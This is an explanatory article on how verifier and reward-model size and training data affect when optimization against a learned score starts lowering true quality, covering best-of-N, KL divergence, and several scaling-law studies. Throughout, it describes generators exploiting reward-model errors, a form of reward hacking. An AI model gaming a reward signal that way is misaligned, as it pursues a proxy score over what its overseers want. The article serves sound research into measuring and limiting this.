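# How verifier size and training data affect the onset of overoptimization

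## What is a learned verifier, and when is it overoptimized?

A learned verifier is a model trained to score how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. Developers use one when a language model can write far more solutions than anyone can check by hand. The verifier ranks the solutions, and the system either returns the highest-ranked one or trains the language model to write more solutions like it. A reward model plays the same role for human preferences. It learns from people's comparisons of answers to a prompt to predict which answer they would pick.

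In both cases the score is only an estimate, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores begins to find solutions on which the estimate is wrong. Overoptimization occurs when, past some point, the scores keep rising while the share of correct solutions falls. The obvious remedy is a better verifier, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or more labelled solutions to learn from, but how much this helps has to be tested by experiment.

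### How a verifier is trained and used

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the standard recipe in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, to write solutions, making two passes over the training problems. They then drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a second model, the verifier, for one pass on the labelled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidates and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

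Best-of-N means drawing N solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. With this method, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, trained on the full training set, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator after two passes because further passes made its solutions too alike. Less varied solutions lower coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. A verifier can only select from the sampled solutions, so the share of problems it gets right cannot exceed coverage.

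An outcome verifier learns from labels for whole solutions. Some of these labels are misleading, because a solution with faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and is labeled correct. A process verifier learns from labels for individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60.

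A verifier can be used either to select solutions or to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes solutions, the verifier's scores serve as rewards, and training updates the generator's parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely. (A generator trained to convince a verifier is also called a prover.) Best-of-N only selects from what an unchanged generator writes, whereas reinforcement learning can lead the generator to write solutions that it would almost never have written before.

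Either way, the optimization target is the proxy score, which is the score the verifier assigns. Developers want true accuracy, the share of selected solutions that a check independent of the verifier finds correct. When no answer key exists, researchers need a substitute for true accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against those, and tracked the fixed model's score, which they called the gold reward.

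### How a wrong solution wins

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-N by comparing the top-scored correct solution with the top-scored incorrect one. An invented example shows how the higher-scoring of the two can change as N grows. Suppose 40% of the generator's solutions are correct and score 0.80, 59% are wrong and score 0.30, and 1% are wrong in a way the verifier misses and score 0.95. Best-of-N returns a correct solution when the candidates include at least one correct solution and none of the overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.59^N.

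| N | Mean proxy score | Coverage | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 64% | 63% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 98% | 91% |
| 16 | 0.82 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The proxy score and coverage rise all the way down the table, but true accuracy peaks at N = 8. The onset of overoptimization is the amount of optimization at which true accuracy, or gold reward, is highest, so here it is N = 8. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define much the same point and call it the hacking threshold.

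This verifier looks excellent on single solutions. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies 99% of solutions correctly and accepts only 1.7% of incorrect ones (its false positive rate). But its average behaviour is a poor guide to what it selects when N is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that 1% hardly changes the result of a benchmark that averages over every solution.

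Real scores spread over a range, and Yano and colleagues work out what happens when they follow bell curves. Let correct solutions have the higher mean score and wrong solutions the wider spread. With few candidates the means decide the contest, and with many the spreads do. The best wrong solution catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

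If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, N* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. The formula gives a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact location of the peak. Its steepness still matters for any claim about verifier size, because a modest improvement in a verifier could push the onset beyond the largest N that anyone tries. The pattern of means and spreads is also realistic. Across the mathematics and programming sets tested with current reward models, correct solutions had the higher mean score and wrong ones often had the larger variance.

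### Gap, plateau and fall

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, gets applied to three quite different curves.

In one kind of overoptimization, the proxy score overstates true quality, but true quality keeps rising. Any noise in the score is enough to cause this gap, because the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates probably ranks first partly because of a lucky error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item. Gao and colleagues treat the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The gold reward then rises by a fixed fraction of each rise in the proxy, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance,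 the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy. The gap widens without limit as the proxy rises, but the gold reward never falls.

In a plateau, true quality levels off. Gui and colleagues derive this result for verifiers whose errors become exponentially rarer as they get larger. Beyond a certain score, a higher score gives no more information about quality. Accuracy can also level off because the system already solves nearly every problem the generator can solve.

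In the strict sense, overoptimization refers only to a fall in gold reward or true accuracy while the proxy score rises. Gui and colleagues prove that if the verifier's errors are independent of the truth, best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are common enough. Quality then falls back towards that of a randomly chosen solution. If the errors are largest on bad solutions, quality can fall below that level, even when the errors are normally distributed.

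Many verifiers show no fall in accuracy at ordinary sampling budgets. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 solutions per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the solutions with scores in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six came from one programming benchmark. One of these six reward models improved accuracy up to N = 2, but accuracy then dropped 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the first extra candidate, including Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points despite its 340 billion parameters. However, the paper also proves that results from a pool of candidates guarantee nothing about values of N larger than the pool, so accuracy that rises up to N = 32 could still peak at N = 500.

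How overoptimization appears also depends on whether performance is measured by gold reward or accuracy. Gold reward is continuous. Gao and colleagues shift it so that the original model averages zero, and heavy optimization can drive it below zero with no obvious floor. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds coverage, so the curves they fitted to gold reward cannot be applied to accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also counts a small slip and a nonsensical solution as equally wrong. Because benchmark accuracy is an average over problems, gains on some problems can cancel losses from overoptimization on others and leave the curve flat.

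### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

To say when a peak arrives, one needs a scale for the amount of optimization. For best-of-N the plainest choice is N. The usual alternative is KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the fraction of the generator's possible outputs that the selected output scores higher than. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. For the best of N draws, the density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N selections, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

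| N | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats, so reaching a large KL with best-of-N requires many samples. The formula doesn't depend on whether the solutions are correct. A rule that sorted solutions alphabetically and returned the last one would also give 5.0 nats at N = 400. The formula therefore measures how strongly one selects, and the harm or benefit must be measured separately. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization took place and expected true reward to measure how well it went.

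The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bound is close when the N samples are unlikely to repeat. With only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Long written solutions seldom repeat word for word, so the formula's error is usually small for them.

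Reinforcement learning has no sample count N, so researchers report either the KL divergence at the peak or the number of training steps before the generator finds an exploit. Neither figure converts into the other or into a best-of-N budget. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The formula for best-of-N's KL divergence pairs 10 nats with N = 60,000, but best-of-N would not necessarily peak there. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it through overoptimization. Part of the reason may be that a model in training can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without changing the score.

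Training steps are no better as a common unit for comparing runs. In the same experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the size of a step depends on settings such as the learning rate. Counting steps until an exploit appears also shows only when one particular flaw was found, and average quality may have peaked at a different time.

It is safest to compare verifiers of different sizes under one method, with the same generator and the same problems. Even then, the peak is hard to locate because curves are flat near the top, so a reported onset is better read as a range. In the invented example, every N from 6 to 10 gives an accuracy within one percentage point of the best, and a test on 500 problems has a standard error of more than one point.

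### Later, or different?

A larger or better-trained verifier could delay the onset of overoptimization, and it could also change what happens afterwards. In the invented example, suppose a better verifier overrates one solution in 1,000 instead of one in 100. The peak moves only from N = 8 to N = 12, but accuracy at the peak rises from 91% to 99%, and accuracy drops below one half at N = 693 instead of N = 69. Measuring only the onset would therefore understate the improvement. With enough candidates, accuracy still goes to zero. It would follow coverage up towards 100% only if the verifier overrated no solutions.

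Cobbe and colleagues reported the first peak for a mathematics verifier. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then fell. They published this curve for only one verifier size, and it cannot settle how size or training data affects the onset of overoptimization. A year later, Gao and colleagues varied reward model size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

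## Does a larger verifier delay the peak in true quality?

Larger reward models delayed the peak in the main experiment on this question. Gao and colleagues found that with more parameters in the reward model, a system could optimize further before the gold reward began to fall, and the gold reward peaked higher. The length of the delay is harder to state because a small change in the fitted curve can correspond to tens of thousands of extra samples. The experiment used reward models that predict preferences, so verifiers that judge correctness need separate tests.

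### How the experiment worked

OpenAI had trained the 6-billion-parameter gold model on human comparisons while building InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Human judgments would have been a better standard, but locating a peak takes far more of them than Gao and colleagues could afford.

A generator wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred, so the labels had no random noise. Gao and colleagues trained each smaller reward model, or proxy, on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies all used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with an added output that gives a single score. Gao and colleagues left two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters out of the analysis because they barely beat chance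 and did not fit the trend.

Gao and colleagues then optimized a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each update. They ran PPO without the penalty that developers often add, which grows with the KL divergence from the original model. Generator size and the amount of training data stayed fixed, so differences between the curves reflect proxy size, apart from random variation. One unit of gold reward equals one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

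The rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts. For example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, which it rated much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

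### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d. For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The gold reward R followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

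In both formulas, α sets how strongly optimization raises the gold reward, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Each method has its own α and β, which are not comparable across methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This was a demanding test because a curve that fits existing data often fails beyond that data.

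The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Curves fitted to the early part of each run also fit the later part, but Gao and colleagues had experimented with the full data when they chose the formula. The formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which they acknowledge is probably wrong. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. Both formulas summarize measurements rather than follow from a theory of how reward models fail.

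The peak lies where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, which gives the peak's location d* and its height R*:

d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*

The caption for the paper's plot of predicted maximum best-of-N scores gives the maximum score as α/(2β), but that is the location of the peak, not its height. The two are equal only when α = 2.

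### How far size moves the peak

For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy and only β changed. Under both methods, β fell roughly logarithmically as the proxies grew, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about the same amount. Because α is fixed under reinforcement learning, the fall in β must move the peak to a larger d. Under best-of-N, the peak moves to a larger d whenever the ratio of α to β rises.

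Gao and colleagues show the coefficients only in plots and mention the shift in the peak's location only in passing, so they don't report how many extra nats or samples a tenfold larger reward model allows. The numbers in the following table are illustrative and assume that, for each method, β falls by a fifth while α stays at 1.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | N at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
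|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.3 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.16 | 3.13 | 9.8 | about 47,000 | 1.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20 | none | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 8.37 | 70 | none | 2.68 |

For best-of-N, the d at which true quality peaks rises by only a quarter. But KL divergence is the square of d, and N grows exponentially with KL divergence, so the onset moves from about 1,400 samples to about 47,000. For the same reason, a small error in β greatly changes the estimated onset. If the true β were 0.152 instead of 0.16, a difference of 5%, the peak would lie near N = 136,000. A delay stated in nats is much less sensitive to such errors than one stated in samples.

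The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive, because d* depends exponentially on α/β. In the table, the same proportional drop in β multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by three and a half.

A developer gets most of the benefit of the better verifier before reaching the later peak. If a developer switches to the reward model with β = 0.16 but still draws 1,400 samples, the gold reward rises from 1.25 to 2.5 × (1 − 0.16 × 2.5) = 1.50. Drawing another 46,000 samples per prompt to reach the new peak adds only 0.06. A parabola is flat near its top, so a developer can stop well short of the peak and lose little. The delay matters more to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is, because it leaves more room before overshooting.

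A logarithmic trend in β cannot continue indefinitely. If a tenfold increase in parameters takes β from 0.20 to 0.16, four further tenfold increases would take it to zero, and the formula would then predict a gold reward that rises forever. Either the trend flattens first or the formula stops working. The proxies in the experiment spanned three tenfold increases in parameters, too few to show which happens.

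Gao and colleagues also suggest what α and β might represent. Ordinary noise in the proxy's scores would lower α relative to the proxy's own rate of increase. A positive β would come mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimization then pushes answers past the length at which this stops being true. On this interpretation, a falling β means that larger reward models stay reliable further from their training data, which would delay the fall in true quality as well as narrow the gap between proxy score and gold reward.

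### Why the delay may differ elsewhere

All the main results come from one environment, the InstructGPT prompts and models. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, but give no measurements. They also used mostly default PPO settings and warn that other settings could produce different trends.

The choice of gold model is a more serious limitation. The gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy is half the size of the gold model. A larger proxy may do better partly because it can reproduce quirks in the gold model's scoring more exactly. Human labels don't come from a similar network, and they are less consistent than the gold model's because people disagree with one another. The delay could therefore be smaller with human labels.

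The gold model also makes mistakes. It rated the pothole answer to the riddle higher than the correct answer, "A sponge", so a proxy that learned the same preference would look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between the labels and what people want, which their experiment cannot detect.

The formulas also assume a peak, since any positive α and β produce one somewhere, even if the gold reward is still rising at the largest N in the data. Not all real proxies produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Although every score is wrong, the ranking is perfect, so best-of-N never causes a systematic decline. A fitted peak beyond the largest N tested is only a prediction that a peak exists.

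A verifier of mathematical solutions might also improve steadily with size, but estimating that trend would take new measurements because accuracy has an upper limit and gold reward does not. Nemotron-340B's losses on programming problems showed that size alone does not guarantee improvement.

### A test with human comparisons

Earlier in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested reward models trained on comparisons made by people, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split the comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained generators by reinforcement learning against a model from the first half and scored the results with held-out models from the second. If the training score rises while the held-out score lags behind, the generator has probably started to exploit errors specific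 to the model it trained against.

The models came in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Generators of all seven sizes were trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs and against a reward model of their own size in the other. Reward models of all seven sizes, trained on the second half of the data, then scored every generator.

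The training and held-out scores agreed closely at first. In the main example, they separated after about 150,000 training samples, with the training score higher. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Much of their evidence is that larger held-out models distinguished more sharply between large and small generators. This suggests that larger reward models are better at judging outputs, but a model that judges well can still be exploited when a generator optimizes against it.

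The two sets of runs allow a more direct comparison because each generator below the largest size trained once against the 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a smaller one. Training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, as scored by a 52-billion-parameter judge. This result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding, but it covers a wider range of sizes and uses human labels.

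However, the judge had the same size and design as the reward model behind the better results, so it may have overrated generators that had learned to exploit its weaknesses. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the training and held-out models could fail in the same ways. The reward models were also trained mostly on answers from models with 52 billion parameters, so the small generators' answers were unlike most of their training data, and some of the runs became unstable and ended early. Finally, the test measures when two scores separate, which can happen while true quality is still rising, so it doesn't locate a peak.

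### Methods without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods also overoptimize. The generator in effect contains its own reward model, whose reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied that answer's probability.

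They trained generators with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalize a wrong preference. For each method and size, they tried seven settings that allowed different amounts of KL divergence. GPT-4 then judged how often each generator's summaries of 256 new posts beat the summaries in the dataset.

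Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter models showed overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were less prone to it, and with IPO they showed little or none. The smallest models also reached much higher KL divergence under the same settings.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape they found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so these results are not enough to distinguish between the two formulas. With 256 posts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about three percentage points, which also makes the exact location of a peak uncertain.

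This experiment cannot isolate the effect of verifier size, because the generator and the implicit reward model are the same network. A larger network might delay the peak because it represents preferences better or because it generates better text to begin with. Gao and colleagues found that generator size barely moved the peak in their setting, which weakly supports the first explanation. The support is weak because they compared only two generator sizes and their training methods differed from those used here.

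Reliance on answer length is one possible cause. In a separate measurement, Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted more of the variation in the implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones. This matches the earlier suggestion that small reward models apply simple rules too broadly. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because correcting for it did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

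They also compared win rates with ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no clear relationship with the quality of the generator's summaries, though for IPO, increasing model size improved both measures. A developer may therefore learn little from ranking accuracy about how well a reward model will hold up under optimization.

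### Replications since 2025

Recent studies have reproduced the rise and fall in true quality in new settings more often than they have varied the size of the reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with scores based on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical runs, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The study compares models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but these appear to be generators, not graders. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still relies on Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues for much of its account of how overoptimization scales.

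Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, which Nvidia built on a different family, Meta's Llama. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, which allows best-of-N up to about 8 nats.

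This design avoids the close resemblance between proxy and gold model in the 2022 experiment, but its published results do not establish the effect of size. Aouad and colleagues mainly studied how the highest gold reward grows with the number of comparisons. They varied proxy size to check whether the same type of curve fitted all three proxies. It did, explaining between 97% and 99% of the variation under best-of-N with noise-free labels. They do not report whether the 4-billion-parameter proxy peaked later than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, and they show full reward curves only for the smallest proxy. Comparing when the proxies peaked would directly test whether the size effect holds in a different model family.

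Their mathematical analysis suggests a limit on how much a larger proxy can help. They prove an upper bound on the gain in gold reward that depends on the KL divergence allowed and the number of comparisons, but not on the number of parameters in the proxy. The bound holds for any method of learning from those comparisons, so in this model a larger proxy can bring the gain closer to the bound but cannot raise the bound itself. In the size experiment of Gao and colleagues, every proxy learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, so the larger proxies could have done better only by making better use of that data.

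However, the proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real reward models work because they generalize from answers they have seen to answers they haven't, and larger models may do this better. The bound is therefore a reason to examine the amount of training data separately, but it doesn't prove that a larger verifier soon stops helping.

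## Does more labelled data delay the peak?

More labelled data raises the highest gold reward that optimization can reach, and in the 2022 experiments it also reduced overoptimization. How far it moves the onset is much less certain. Researchers have fitted a law to the peak's height but not its position. The effect is hard to isolate partly because "more data" can mean more comparisons, more varied prompts or more careful labels, and most experiments change several of these at once.

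### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data as well as the size of the reward model. They used both best-of-N and reinforcement learning to optimize against 12-million-parameter proxies, each trained on a different number of comparisons. For best-of-N they also ran every combination of proxy size and data size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

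With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and using them to choose the best of 1,000 answers achieved little. Above that threshold, every size improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. But larger models did not cross the threshold with much less data than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues add that this contradicted some other results inside OpenAI and could be an artifact of their setup.

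A model trained on few comparisons also receives few updates, so the threshold might reflect too little training rather than too little data. To check, they tested four passes over 2,000 comparisons against one pass over 8,000. The table gives the validation loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct choice in held-out comparisons. Assigning equal probability to both choices gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

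| Training data | Passes | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

At this scale, the three extra passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while the 6,000 new comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose one size below the threshold and one above it, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons.

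The coefficients α and β varied less regularly with data size than with model size. The onset depends on the ratio of α to β, so an irregular trend in either coefficient makes the onset hard to predict. In the experiment, more data led to less overoptimization, but the results don't provide a rule for how much it delays the peak.

### Can loss stand in for robustness?

Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of parameters and data produced that loss. If this were true, a developer could choose the cheapest mix that reaches a given loss, and could estimate robustness from held-out comparisons without running a large search. They plotted validation loss against gold reward at N = 1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

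Two reward models could look equally robust in a test at one value of N and still begin to overoptimize at very different points. For example, the best-of-N formula gives a gold reward of about 1.25 at N = 1,000 both with α = 1 and β = 0.2 and with α = 0.8 and β = 0.118. The first curve peaks near N = 1,400, and the second near N = 270,000.

Validation loss also has the same weakness as ranking accuracy. It averages over ordinary pairs of answers, so it barely changes when the verifier's flaws are confined to the answers with extreme scores that a large search selects.

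More data cannot always substitute for more parameters in lowering loss. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using the votes on each answer as labels. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss fell steadily with more data. The 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any.

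### A law for the height of the peak

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the formula for data size that the earlier work lacked. They trained each of their three proxy sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and about a third concerned programming. For each of 1,000 training prompts, a 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 600 answers, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs, using each answer once. On the 128 test prompts, they recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N up to 8,192.

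With M standing for the number of comparisons, they fitted

peak gold reward = a + b·√(ln M)

to ten proxies of each size. With noise-free labels and best-of-N, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, 98.9% for the 1.7-billion and 97.2% for the 4-billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M only 57.1%. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. Under the fitted formula, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the peak by 0.42b, the next tenfold increase by 0.37b and the one after that by 0.33b.

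The square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a formula with plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root formula. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the test favoured the square root. The formulas are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) only runs from 2.53 to 3.55 over the whole experiment, and it deviates from a straight line in ln M by at most 4% of that range. They diverge slowly beyond it. If both curves pass through the same end points, a further hundredfold increase in data adds 59% to the improvement made so far under the square-root formula and 74% under the ln M formula.

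Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They drew each label at random, with the better answer more likely to win when its gold reward was much higher. This changed about a third of the labels. Under best-of-N, the same type of curve still explained at least about 95% of the variation, though plain ln M now fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

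They also replaced best-of-N with a method that reweights the 8,192 sampled answers, so that an answer's weight grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the fits were almost identical to those for best-of-N. But both methods only select among answers the original generator has written, so the law still needs to be tested in actual reinforcement learning.

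### The theory behind the law

The form of the curve comes from a simplified model of alignment. Imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, sees the M comparisons and the admissible answers and then picks one. If its KL divergence from the original generator is at most K, Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over μ satisfies

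gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each has its own short proof.

Start with K. The original generator chooses without knowing any rewards, so the reward R of its choice is normal with mean μ. For any positive number t, the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is then e^(t²σ²/2). (If a prompt has no admissible answer, the average is smaller, which only helps.) A standard inequality states that when a distribution changes by a KL divergence of K, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

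t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

If we divide by t and set t = √(2K)/σ, we get gain ≤ σ√(2K). This bound matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where gold reward rose with the square root of KL divergence.

For the data term, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best answer that is both admissible and among those compared, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be that answer's advantage over μ, or zero if none beats μ. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over the candidates, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

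t × gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

which is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same choice of t, with that substitution, completes the proof.

This second argument assumes that the policy knows the exact reward of every compared answer, so the limit holds for both perfect and noisy labels and depends only on how many relevant answers the data cover. With p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data does not quite double the limit, because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

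Aouad and colleagues also construct a system whose gain is within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when K and M are large. The system compares every pair among roughly √(2M) answers. Its proxy is the posterior mean, which is the expected gold reward of an answer given all the comparisons.

That choice rules out overoptimization in the strict sense. If every answer's score equals its expected gold reward given the data, then the average score of the selected answers equals their average gold reward, however the policy selects them, so raising the score can't lower the gold reward. Once the data limit is reached, further optimization leads to a plateau, not a decline. Aouad and colleagues warn that optimizing beyond this limit risks overoptimization, but their theorem doesn't imply a decline.

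When an answer resembles nothing in the training data, an ordinary reward model may extrapolate and give it a very high score, unlike a posterior mean, which falls back towards the average. These high scores can cause the fall in gold reward that the theory leaves out.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The curve fits well, but the number of comparisons may not explain it. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the smallest training set covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Answers to two prompts represent little of what users ask, and the poor performance on 128 new prompts of a reward model trained on them could come from the narrow range of prompts as much as from the small number of labels.

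Proxies with more data also received more training. Each update used 600 comparisons and each proxy made a single pass over its data, so the number of updates ranged from 1 to 500. The researchers chose the learning rate, which controls the size of an update, in pilot runs with 75,000 comparisons, or 125 updates, and used it for every proxy. At that rate, the first update changes each weight by at most about 0.00001, while the weights in the layer that produces the score start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.02. Small changes can add up across a network, but the proxy trained on 600 comparisons is still close to untrained. Extra passes over the small training sets, a check that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022, would show how much of the curve is due to the small number of updates.

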